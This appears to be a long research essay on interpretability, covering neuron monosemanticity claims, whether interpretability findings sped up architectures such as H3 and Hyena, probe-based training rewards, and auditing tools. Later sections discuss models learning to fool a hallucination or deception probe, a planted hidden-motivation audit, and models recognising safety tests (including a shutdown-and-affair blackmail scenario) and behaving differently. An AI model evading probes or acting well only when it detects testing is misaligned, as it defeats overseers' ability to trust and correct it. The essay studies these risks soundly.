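His main example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline that cats' faces and car fronts share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes push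 it in the opposite direction. He says the network contains more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose or shape that different objects can have.

The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Under superposition, the concepts that share a neuron need not be related. Cammarata instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones during training. One neuron in a language model responds to the letters "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responds to "pr" and to seemingly random strings that are encoded web addresses containing words with "pr".

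Mixed neurons, which respond to more than one feature, are not conclusive evidence for superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores one feature as the activations (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere and there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features. Clean neurons, which respond to only one feature each, also would not show that superposition is absent elsewhere, such as in the lists of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer.

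Cammarata studied the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. Each neuron can take positive or negative values, and he counts the two sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

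The figure comes from a preliminary audit and depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata allows a job to include small related offshoots and sets aside some weak activations. Counting poles instead of whole neurons also makes single meanings more common, because a neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated has two meanings, while each of its poles has one. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* notes that he calls the essay a working hypothesis and that a technical companion paper was still to come.

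People have compared the 90 per cent with the 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL that his project at OpenAI explained. The comparison would be misleading even if the models were the same. The 2023 project counted a neuron as explained if a short description written by GPT-4 accounted for more than half of the variance in its activations, and 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons passed. The new test is whether a neuron has one main meaning. In every thousand words, a neuron might reach strength 10 on one word, always in connection with bargains, and strength 1 on two hundred others for no clear reason. "Bargains" would describe its main meaning well but account for less than 40 per cent of the variance, so the neuron could pass the new test but would fail the old one.

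Cammarata has also returned to GPT-2 XL. Using current AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But both the tools and the definition of success have changed since 2023, so nobody can tell from the two numbers how much each change contributed to the improvement.

Some independent evidence supports paying more attention to neurons. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its perceptron blocks as with the features of sparse autoencoders. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. The result does not show that each neuron has a single meaning, but it removes one reason for replacing neurons with something else.

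Reactions to the essay ranged from enthusiastic to sceptical. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thought the definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of the examples still looked mixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, was also sceptical.

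A loose definition is a danger here. With enough imagination, a person can find something in common between almost any two objects, and an AI system that writes explanations can do it even faster. The V-shape explanation is better than a clever story because it predicts that, in new images, pointed flames should activate the neuron and round shells should not. The companion paper would have to show that descriptions of language neurons pass this kind of test on texts that weren't used to write them.

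Even a convincing result would leave much of a transformer unexplained. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, already considered the perceptron blocks fairly tractable, but in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* he expected attention to need a different method and did not expect any single tool to prevail. In an October 2024 talk quoted in Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio went further, saying that for fundamental reasons he did not think people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might get some interesting clues.

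### Is there a threshold?

Bushnaq judged the tools of 2023 quite safe to publish but not much help to AI safety. One could generalise this into a threshold at which methods become both useful for safety and dangerous to publish. Researchers could then publish freely until they reached the threshold, and would only have to recognise when they had.

The evidence does not fit this picture well. The simpler methods that matched autoencoders at detecting lies were somewhat useful for safety, though they revealed no algorithms. Architecture designers took an interest in induction heads long before anyone understood a whole language model. The complexity results also suggest a gradual scale, because quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find and give some of the control over a model that minimal circuits would.

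A threshold is more plausible for one use, guaranteeing that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda's second criticism of Cammarata is a worry that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. The neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL form about 47 billion pairs, and far more combinations of three or more. Knowing the main function of 90 per cent of neurons, or even of all of them, would not rule out such a danger.

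An engineer who wants a better model does not need such a complete understanding, since understanding one component may be enough to improve the model. Interpretability could therefore produce useful capability insights well before it produces safety guarantees. This is close to what Soares feared. It supports his position better than if both required the same level of understanding, because safety and capabilities would then benefit at the same time. However, safety researchers want more from interpretability than guarantees. Explaining one harmful behaviour can help them remove it even if they do not understand the rest of the network.

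### If Cammarata is right

If Cammarata's claim is true, reverse engineering would take much less work, but this wouldn't refute the theorems about circuits, since finding neurons that respond to a concept was already one of the easy problems. His results would be evidence that trained networks have the helpful structure that Adolfi and colleagues thought possible but unlikely. Even with a list of what the neurons respond to, researchers would still have to work out how the neurons interact before they could extract an algorithm that a designer might use.

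Readable neurons would make findings easier to rediscover, because anyone can download Qwen3-32B and look at its neurons, and much of Cammarata's contribution was asking a new question about an old image. Arora and colleagues had published a related finding months before him. A secret of this kind would probably not have lasted long. But readable neurons would also make it easier for a small group with AI tools to work without outside contributors, so secrecy would hinder safety research less.

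Cammarata expects understanding to build on itself, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as solved clues do in a crossword. He also thinks larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. If he is right, people who pool their explanations will progress faster than people who keep them apart. They could do this without publishing, but an open project could draw on more people. Openness would also help everyone who wants to use the results for capabilities, and faster progress would leave less time to notice that the results had become dangerous.

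Soares wanted researchers to become more private before that point. If Cammarata is right, the point is closer than most of them believed in 2025. But the critics quoted by IBTimes UK and Hindustan Times disputed whether the claim was true or important, and none objected that publishing it might speed up capabilities. Goodfire can still decide how much of its method to include in the companion paper, but it can no longer withhold the idea that neurons are worth reading, which would be the idea hazard in Bostrom's terms. Other laboratories can test that idea on their own models without waiting for the details.

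## Whether understanding models has made them more capable

Other laboratories gain from an idea like Cammarata's only if they can use it to build better models. Since 2022, several language model designers have credited interpretability research or used it directly, so there is now some evidence on whether this happens.

A capability gain should count as an effect of interpretability only if an interpretability finding was needed for it, the gain came sooner because of the finding, and it survives at scale. "Needed" means that the designers used something they learned from the finding and could not easily have learned elsewhere. Timing matters because *c*, in the inequality for withholding, is a number of months. If a rival would have published the same design in March and interpretability let someone publish it in January, *c* is at most two, however good the design is. Scale matters because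 many changes that improve small models make no difference to large ones. Counting how often papers credit interpretability would be a poor test, because researchers credit earlier work generously, and a finding cited in an introduction may have changed nothing in the design.

Companies seldom explain how they built their leading models, so a shortage of public cases in which interpretability made models more capable is only weak evidence that there are no private ones.

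### Induction heads

The best-known case starts with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic sought to explain in-context learning. This is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or task from its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by comparing the model's prediction error on the 500th token of a text with its error on the 50th. The more the error falls, the better the model uses what it has already read.

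Their candidate was the induction head circuit. In the sequence "red fox ran home red", its first head marks the position of "fox" as preceded by "red". At the final "red", the second head uses this mark to locate "fox" and raises the probability that "fox" comes next. The second head needs the first head's output, so the circuit appears in models with two layers of attention but not in models with one.

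The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the model has not simply memorised that foxes are red. To build this into their definition, Olsson and colleagues showed models a random sequence of tokens twice. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had come next the first time and made that token more likely.

They then made a much bolder claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that the heads form early, during a short period in which in-context learning also improves sharply. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models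 was mainly correlational.

Later experiments support part of this. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off all the induction heads in three models that had to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, and switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how the circuit arises in a simplified transformer and found that the training time needed for it to emerge grows with the square of the input length. An engineer might conceivably use this to choose the length of training texts, although the result concerns a minimal task.

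### From the circuit to H3

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this. They read the text once and keep a running summary, called the state, which they update at each token:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ,  *y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ.

Here *u*ᵢ is the input at position *i*, *x*ᵢ is the state and *y*ᵢ is the output. Training sets the matrices **A**, **B**, **C** and **D**, which then stay the same for every token. Such a layer takes little compute, but it can't keep one token and ignore another based on their content. In 2022, state space models were clearly worse at language than transformers.

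Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used Olsson and colleagues' work to find out why. They chose two small artificial tasks that test the abilities behind induction heads. In associative recall, the model reads key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and has to produce the matching value. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2. In the induction head task, a special marker appears once in the middle of a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. Two-layer transformers solved both tasks perfectly. Two existing state space layers, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 86 and 78 per cent on associative recall, where guessing gives 25, and 36 and 7 per cent on the induction head task.

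Fu and colleagues concluded that these layers lacked two abilities, storing a token that follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It computes three signals from the input, called **Q**, **K** and **V** as in attention, and combines them as

**Q** ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V**),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift layer delays its input by one position, and the diagonal layer can keep a running total. A simplified version of their construction shows how this solves associative recall. One part of the layer is responsible for the key "a", so its **K** and **Q** are 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere, while **V** holds the values:

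| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **K**: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **K** delayed by one position | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **V**: value at this position | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Delayed **K** × **V** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Q**: is this token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output: **Q** × running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

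The delayed signal blocks the 4 but lets the 2 through, because the token before the 2 was "a". The running total keeps the 2 until "a" appears again. H3 scored 99.8 per cent on associative recall and 100 per cent on the induction head task.

The delay does the same job as the first head in the induction circuit, which also tells each position what came before it. Fu and colleagues make this connection in an appendix, where they sketch how two attention layers would solve the task and note that the first one approximates a shift. The connection is substantive, but they also took the multiplications from linear attention, a cheaper variant of attention, and associative recall was an old test for neural networks. They cite work that used it in 2016, before anyone had described induction heads. Olsson and colleagues contributed a reason to believe that the test matters for language.

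### What H3 gained, and from where

Fu and colleagues compared the perplexity of models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They also trained hybrids, in which two of the twelve layers use attention.

| Model | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
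|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer (attention in every layer) | – | 20.6 |

Without attention, H3 improved on Gated State Spaces by 3 points and came close to the transformer, which is good evidence that the recall tasks had identified a real weakness. The H3 hybrid attracted the most notice because it beat the transformer by a full point. But a hybrid using the older layer, which had failed both small tests, beat the transformer by 0.8, so replacing that layer with H3 accounts for at most 0.2 of the one-point lead. This is probably because the two attention layers can do the recall themselves. Fu and colleagues called their hybrid's success surprising, which suggests that they had not predicted it from their understanding of induction heads.

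The hybrids kept a small advantage at larger sizes. With 2.7 billion parameters, the H3 hybrid had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large collection of texts, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an openly available transformer of the same size. A different group trained GPT-Neo, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

H3 also needs less computation than attention on long texts. Its computation grows roughly as *N* log *N* for a text of *N* tokens, while that of attention grows as *N*². Going from 2,000 tokens to 64,000 multiplies H3's computation by about 47 and attention's by 1,024. In practice, a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens a second after a prompt of 1,536 tokens, compared with 520 for a comparable transformer. These savings are a general property of state space models. To train H3 at this size, Fu and colleagues also needed FlashConv, a new way of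 running such layers efficiently on graphics chips, which did not come from research on circuits.

A few months later, several of the same researchers introduced Hyena in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). Hyena extends H3 to any number of multiplications and replaces its delay and running total with more flexible filters that can span the whole text. The researchers chose between designs using a larger set of small tasks, which they describe as grounded in mechanistic interpretability. At 131,000 tokens, Hyena still solved associative recall 97 per cent of the time, while H3, which had passed the short version of the test, fell below 1 per cent. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters matched a transformer while using about 20 per cent fewer arithmetic operations. Hyena became faster than well-optimised attention only once texts reached somewhere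 between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens it was a hundred times faster.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), a blog post by the Stanford laboratory Hazy Research about its Hyena model, states that the work would not have been possible without several earlier advances. One is research on how transformers work, for which it lists Olsson and colleagues first. The others are earlier long-sequence models, including H3, and better ways of describing long filters. If all of these were necessary, Hyena depended on interpretability research, but also on the other advances. It is harder to say whether interpretability led to the design sooner. The laboratory was already working on long sequences and knew that its models did badly on language, so it might have tried associative recall anyway. It is plausible that interpretability sped up the work by some months, but nobody can show that it did.

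### Did the gains last?

Chan replied to the alarm over H3 that designers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that, as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to leading models or persisted with scaling. He mentioned Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods which use more computation tend to beat methods with human insight built in. A participant in the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, asked for exceptions other than attention, listed skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged), better ways of encoding a token's position, and layer normalisation. These structures lasted, but that doesn't mean they came from interpretability.

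Chan was right about H3 itself, which no leading language model is known to use. His reply looks weaker for later designs based on it. In December 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba. Dao had co-designed H3, and Gu had given advice on its architecture. Mamba's basic block combines H3's block with an ordinary block of neurons. Mamba's main innovation is that the content of each token determines what the state keeps, which Gu and Dao motivated with small copying and induction tasks. AI21 Labs and Nvidia later combined Mamba layers with attention in much larger language models. Evo 2, a model of DNA with up to 40 billion parameters, is built from successors to Hyena.

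Hybrids of this general kind have since become serious competitors. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports results in which they beat transformers on both benchmarks and long texts. The theoretical explanation is that hybrids can represent more kinds of functions, an argument that does not depend on what circuits a trained transformer contains. The original post about H3 said this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, a prediction that now looks less safe.

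So the architecture has survived at scale, but it is much less clear that interpretability's contribution has. Hybrids keep some attention layers, and attention is where induction heads occur. Olsson and colleagues' work helps to explain why a few such layers are worth keeping, but designers had already discovered this by trying it, with Gated State Spaces as well as H3. The most defensible conclusion is that research on induction heads helped an important line of work that had other sources of ideas at the time. This is a real capability externality, though its *c* is probably small.

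A participant in the same discussion looked instead at the number of attempts. He thought that papers using interpretability for capabilities vastly outnumbered those using it for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and that the capability papers all seemed to rely on Anthropic's work on transformer circuits. Others replied by citing alignment techniques that had grown out of interpretability, such as steering a model by adding a direction to its activations. Chan objected that most mechanistic interpretability did not aim to produce a specific technique for either purpose. He also accepted that the lack of lasting gains so far is little evidence about the future, in line with what he and Hobbhahn had written about publications in general.

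### Small tests for large models

H3's method may have influenced designers more than its layer did. Testing a new architecture properly means training a large model, which is expensive. Designers have since assembled collections of small tasks, including recall, memorisation and compression, on which they can test a candidate after minutes of training. They check that scores on these tasks correlate with performance at larger scale, then use the tasks to improve the design before paying for a full run. Some also examine the internals of competing architectures during associative recall and find differences that accuracy scores alone do not show.

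Suppose a laboratory has ten candidate designs and a proper test of each takes 1,000 machine hours. If small tasks can reliably eliminate eight of them, the laboratory saves 8,000 hours. Hobbhahn and Chan described this kind of speedup in ordinary engineering. Because the effect would be spread over many projects and not credited to any single model, the standard of attribution used here may underestimate it. But the saving depends on the small tasks ranking the designs correctly. H3 passed at 20 tokens and failed at 131,000, so a laboratory that had relied on the short test alone would have been misled about long texts.

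### Attention sinks

Another case began with an oddity that anyone could see by plotting where a model's attention goes. An attention head gives every earlier token a score *s* and converts the scores into weights by the formula

weight of token *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ).

Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Many heads put most of it on the first token, whatever that token is. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. Engineers had tried to save memory during long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens, but the models broke down as soon as the first ones were dropped. Xiao's team largely fixed this by also keeping a handful of initial tokens. The models could then run on very long streams of text without retraining, though they still could not use the dropped tokens.

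This is a better case than H3 by the standard set above, because the fix follows directly from the observation and works on models that people already use. Later designers removed the cause. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, add a learned term to the denominator of the attention formula, so that a head can attend to almost nothing. If a hundred tokens all score −10, the ordinary formula still divides all of the attention among them. With an extra term equal to 1, they receive less than half a per cent in total.

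In the same year, researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team found another solution, a gate that can scale down a head's output after the attention step. It made training more stable, improved performance and greatly reduced attention sinks. Alibaba used it in its Qwen3-Next models, so the gain clearly held at scale. But the team found the gate by comparing about thirty variants, which a laboratory could have done without knowing about attention sinks. The sinks mainly helped explain why the gate worked.

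Plotting attention weights is interpretability only in the broad sense, because it does not recover a learned algorithm. The improvement in efficiency and stability was modest, and other engineers who dropped the first tokens would have run into the same breakdown and looked for its cause.

### Turning a probe into a reward

In all these cases, designers took an idea from interpretability and then trained their models in the usual way. Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training itself. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the company explains the aim with a model that trains on solutions to maths problems written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate, because ordinary training makes it learn everything in the data. An analyst with a sparse autoencoder can break the update into parts. For a feature with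 direction *d*, the calculation is

average over tokens *t* of *z*ₜ (*d* · *g*ₜ),

where *z*ₜ is how active the feature is at token *t* and *g*ₜ is the gradient, the direction in which training would change the activations there. The result estimates how much the text would affect that feature. If the features have reliable labels, a developer could keep the maths and reject the pirate.

Goodfire's most detailed published example concerns hallucinations and uses the simpler tool of a probe. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. This works well for maths and code, since a program can check the answer cheaply. Checking the facts in a long essay takes another strong model with access to a search engine. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of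 this checking with probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly available Google model with 12 billion parameters. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Gemma answers questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out every factual claim and uses web search to label it as supported or hallucinated.
2. The researchers train two probes on Gemma's activations. One locates the claims in a text, and the other estimates the probability that a claim is hallucinated.
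3. When that probability is high, Gemma receives the claim again in a separate context. It must maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Gemini grades many of these responses, and the researchers train two more probes to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads each response, and the relevant probe scores it from the copy's activations. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on the subject.
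6. When the finished model is in use, it writes 32 responses to each suspicious claim. A majority vote decides between retracting and correcting, and the response with the highest probe score goes into the text.

If the model writes that a composer was born in 1871 and this triggers the second probe, the model might express uncertainty about the year or replace it. Because the reward is a product, an illegible correction receives almost no reward even if the probe scores it highly.

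The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from training the model to make fewer false claims. Another 13 came from successful retractions and corrections, and 35 came from inserting these into the text while the model was still writing, which led it to make fewer false claims in the text that followed. Gemma without this training, but with the same probes and insertions, produced roughly 31 per cent fewer hallucinations, so about half of the full reduction requires no training on a probe.

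The probes picked up information that Gemma could not express in words. When the researchers asked Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10 and picked the best of 256, the result was nearly 15 percentage points worse than with the probes. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, and Gemini could have supplied the rewards directly, so the benefit of interpretability was a much lower price. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

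The evidence is limited to one medium-sized model and one type of error. The same grader produced the training labels and measured the hallucinations, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes, although the researchers checked many labels by hand. In rare cases, repeated insertions made the text degenerate.

### Can the model learn to fool the probe?

Many safety researchers object to any training of this sort. A probe for hallucination detects a certain pattern in the model's activations. If training penalises that pattern, the model can avoid the penalty by hallucinating less or by representing its hallucinations differently. The second may be easier, and it would leave the model hallucinating as much as before while the probe no longer detected it. This would be a nuisance with hallucinations but could be disastrous with deception, because developers hope to use interpretability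 to check whether a finished model is deceiving them.

Goodfire agrees that naive versions fail this way. Its main safeguard is to run the probes on a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained can affect the copy's activations only through the text it writes, so rearranging its own internal representations earns no reward. It could still learn to write false corrections that score well on the probe, so Prasad and colleagues also used Gemini to measure success. By that measure, genuine fixes and retractions increased during training. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so training had apparently left that information intact.

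Goodfire's broader principle is to avoid working against what the model learns from the data. Deleting the pirate direction from every update fails because pirate speech still lowers the error, so the model finds another way to represent it. Other methods give the model an easier alternative. For example, retracting a doubtful claim is easy, and probably easier than finding a phrase that fools a probe. Prasad and colleagues say their result depends on this comparison and accept that it could change with more training.

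Deception may well be a harder case. A model unsure about a birth year gains little from hiding its uncertainty. If deceiving its examiners earned a model high rewards on other tasks, training would keep reinforcing deception, and evading the probe could become the easiest way to earn both those rewards and the probe's. The hallucination experiment provides little evidence about this situation.

Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability methods for training and reserving others for testing. Methods used in training must take little compute because they run millions of times, while tests before release can be slow and thorough. The company admits that this works only to the extent that the methods differ. If they all assume that models store features in the same way, they could all fail at once when a model stops doing so. Goodfire calls its proposed solutions hypothetical and wants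 extensive tests before anyone uses them on a leading model.

Hobbhahn and Chan's reason for keeping some tests for deception in reserve therefore also applies to published training methods. But developers can think of training against a probe on their own, and they would learn from published experiments which versions fail.

### A safety gain or a capability gain?

Reducing hallucinations can improve both safety and capability. People who rely on a model are safer if it admits uncertainty, and they are also more willing to pay for it. The two kinds of response in the experiment help to separate these effects. Of the false claims that the probes caught, the trained model properly retracted 36 per cent and fixed 22 per cent. Retractions make the model more honest about what it doesn't know without adding knowledge, while fixes supply the right answer, which is closer to what people usually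 mean by capability.

The training hardly changed Gemma's general skills. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent, while its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 72.3 to 73.0. Gemma made about as many factual claims as before, so its gain in accuracy did not come from saying less. On this evidence, the training made Gemma more reliable but not more intelligent, which is mainly a safety gain.

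The method adds more to capabilities than the result does. Developers have struggled to apply reinforcement learning to work that no program can check, and a probe can in principle be used to reward anything a model represents internally. Goodfire expects its approach to let models learn more from less data, and says the same techniques will also help with alignment. That fits the view that safety and capabilities grow in proportion. The company says it is not trying to create superintelligence through self-improving AI, but others who read its papers are free to try.

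Making the reward ninety times cheaper also does not make the model ninety times better. If checking answers makes up a tenth of the cost of a training run, the saving is just under 10 per cent of the total. The saving matters more where checking was too expensive for anyone to attempt the training. Prasad and colleagues want to try the method next on flattery and on needlessly long code and reasoning. Less flattery would mostly benefit safety, but a model that reasons just as well in fewer words is cheaper to run, and its developer can spend the savings on more capability.

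## Whether AI safety depends on interpretability

Interpretability research may be worth some increase in capabilities if nobody can make AI safe without it. Amodei made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He thinks that tests of a model's behaviour can't rule out deception, and that people must therefore learn to read its internals before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

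### Why behaviour may not be enough

Nobody designs a model's inner workings, so training could produce an unintended tendency to deceive people or seek power. Testers can look for this by talking to the model, as Anthropic does. Amodei compares this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but a dangerous person has good reason to give the same answer as a harmless one.

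Amodei admitted in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in realistic use, although models had lied in experiments that pushed them to lie. He attributed this partly to opacity, since researchers could not catch a model in the middle of planning a deception. There may also have been little deception to catch, and behavioural tests alone could not settle which explanation was right.

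Later evidence supports his distrust of such tests. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and safety training made these remarks more common. Removing the remarks made the models take covert actions more often, and adding them made covert actions rarer. Good behaviour in a test may therefore depend partly on recognising the test. But the researchers found this by editing written reasoning, without looking at activations, so the study does not show that only interpretability can solve the problem.

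Amodei hopes eventually to have a "brain scan" that would find most serious problems in a model, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards. Developers would scan the model, correct what they found and scan it again. As with training against a probe, the corrections could hide a flaw from the scan instead of removing it.

Amodei's own estimates are also a problem for the plan. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these estimates, the scan would arrive at least three years after the AI. He hoped that restrictions on chip exports to China would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but even the whole lead would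 be shorter than the gap. Anthropic set itself the more modest goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei's main answer is that interpretability does not have to be complete to be useful, because each advance lets developers diagnose more problems.

### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded. Interpretability tools helped some of them, though they might have succeeded without the tools.

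A later version of the game is harder to win by other means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that the company trained to have a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. According to The Decoder, the motivation is reward model sycophancy, which means doing whatever the automatic graders used in training are supposed to score highly. To win, an auditor has to identify that motivation, not just list the habits.

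Interpretability tools had helped auditors win before, but only by leading them to the training data that had instilled the motivation. In a real model's training data, such documents might be extremely rare or absent. Anthropic therefore wanted a tool that could find the motivation in the model itself.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented such a tool. It works somewhat like a sparse autoencoder, but with a short piece of prose in the middle in place of a long list of numbers. Both of its modules start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The activation reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces an approximation *ĥ* of the original activation. Training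 reduces the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which explanations that lead to better reconstructions earn higher rewards.

This method does not require anyone to know the correct explanation of an activation. One module, the verbalizer, describes the activation in words, and a second module reconstructs the activation from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have contained much of the information in the activation. The two modules could, however, develop a private code that only looks like English. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of texts and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far during later training. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into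 French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the modules were mostly relying on the ordinary meaning of the words.

After the training on summaries, the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent, so the explanations still do not capture 20 to 40 per cent of the variance.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". The tool's explanation of the model's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote this explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The change worked about half the time, and the most common endings were then "mouse" and "house". The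 explanation evidently captured something that influenced the next line, although the edit did not give the model a fully coherent new plan.

### Unspoken test awareness

The most important use of the tool so far concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But explanations of its activations described the scenario as constructed to manipulate it.

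To measure how common this was, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript and gave the explanation for each to an automatic grader. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 explanations clearly treated the situation as a test. Two researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent of them.

| Material | Transcripts that showed awareness |
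|---|---|
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark | 26% |
| Internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |

The Decoder adds that the share exceeded 5 per cent in ten of the 16 evaluations, and that in most of them the model hardly ever wrote that it was in a test.

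The grader needs to flag only one of a transcript's 50 explanations for the transcript to count as showing awareness. If it wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly count about 5 per cent of transcripts as showing awareness. The rate for ordinary conversations was below 1 per cent, which suggests fewer than about one error in 5,000 explanations. Errors may still be more common on tests, where the grader can easily mistake a description of the task for recognition of a test. Both Claude Code sessions that the grader flagged were conversations about designing evaluations.

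Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the measure fell, as it should, when they made the test scenarios more realistic, and that it moved in the expected direction when they steered the model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness. This is good evidence that the tool detects something real, but it does not show that awareness caused the good behaviour. For example, some explanations on SWE-bench Verified named the benchmark, but a model might recognise a well-known set of problems without that affecting its honesty.

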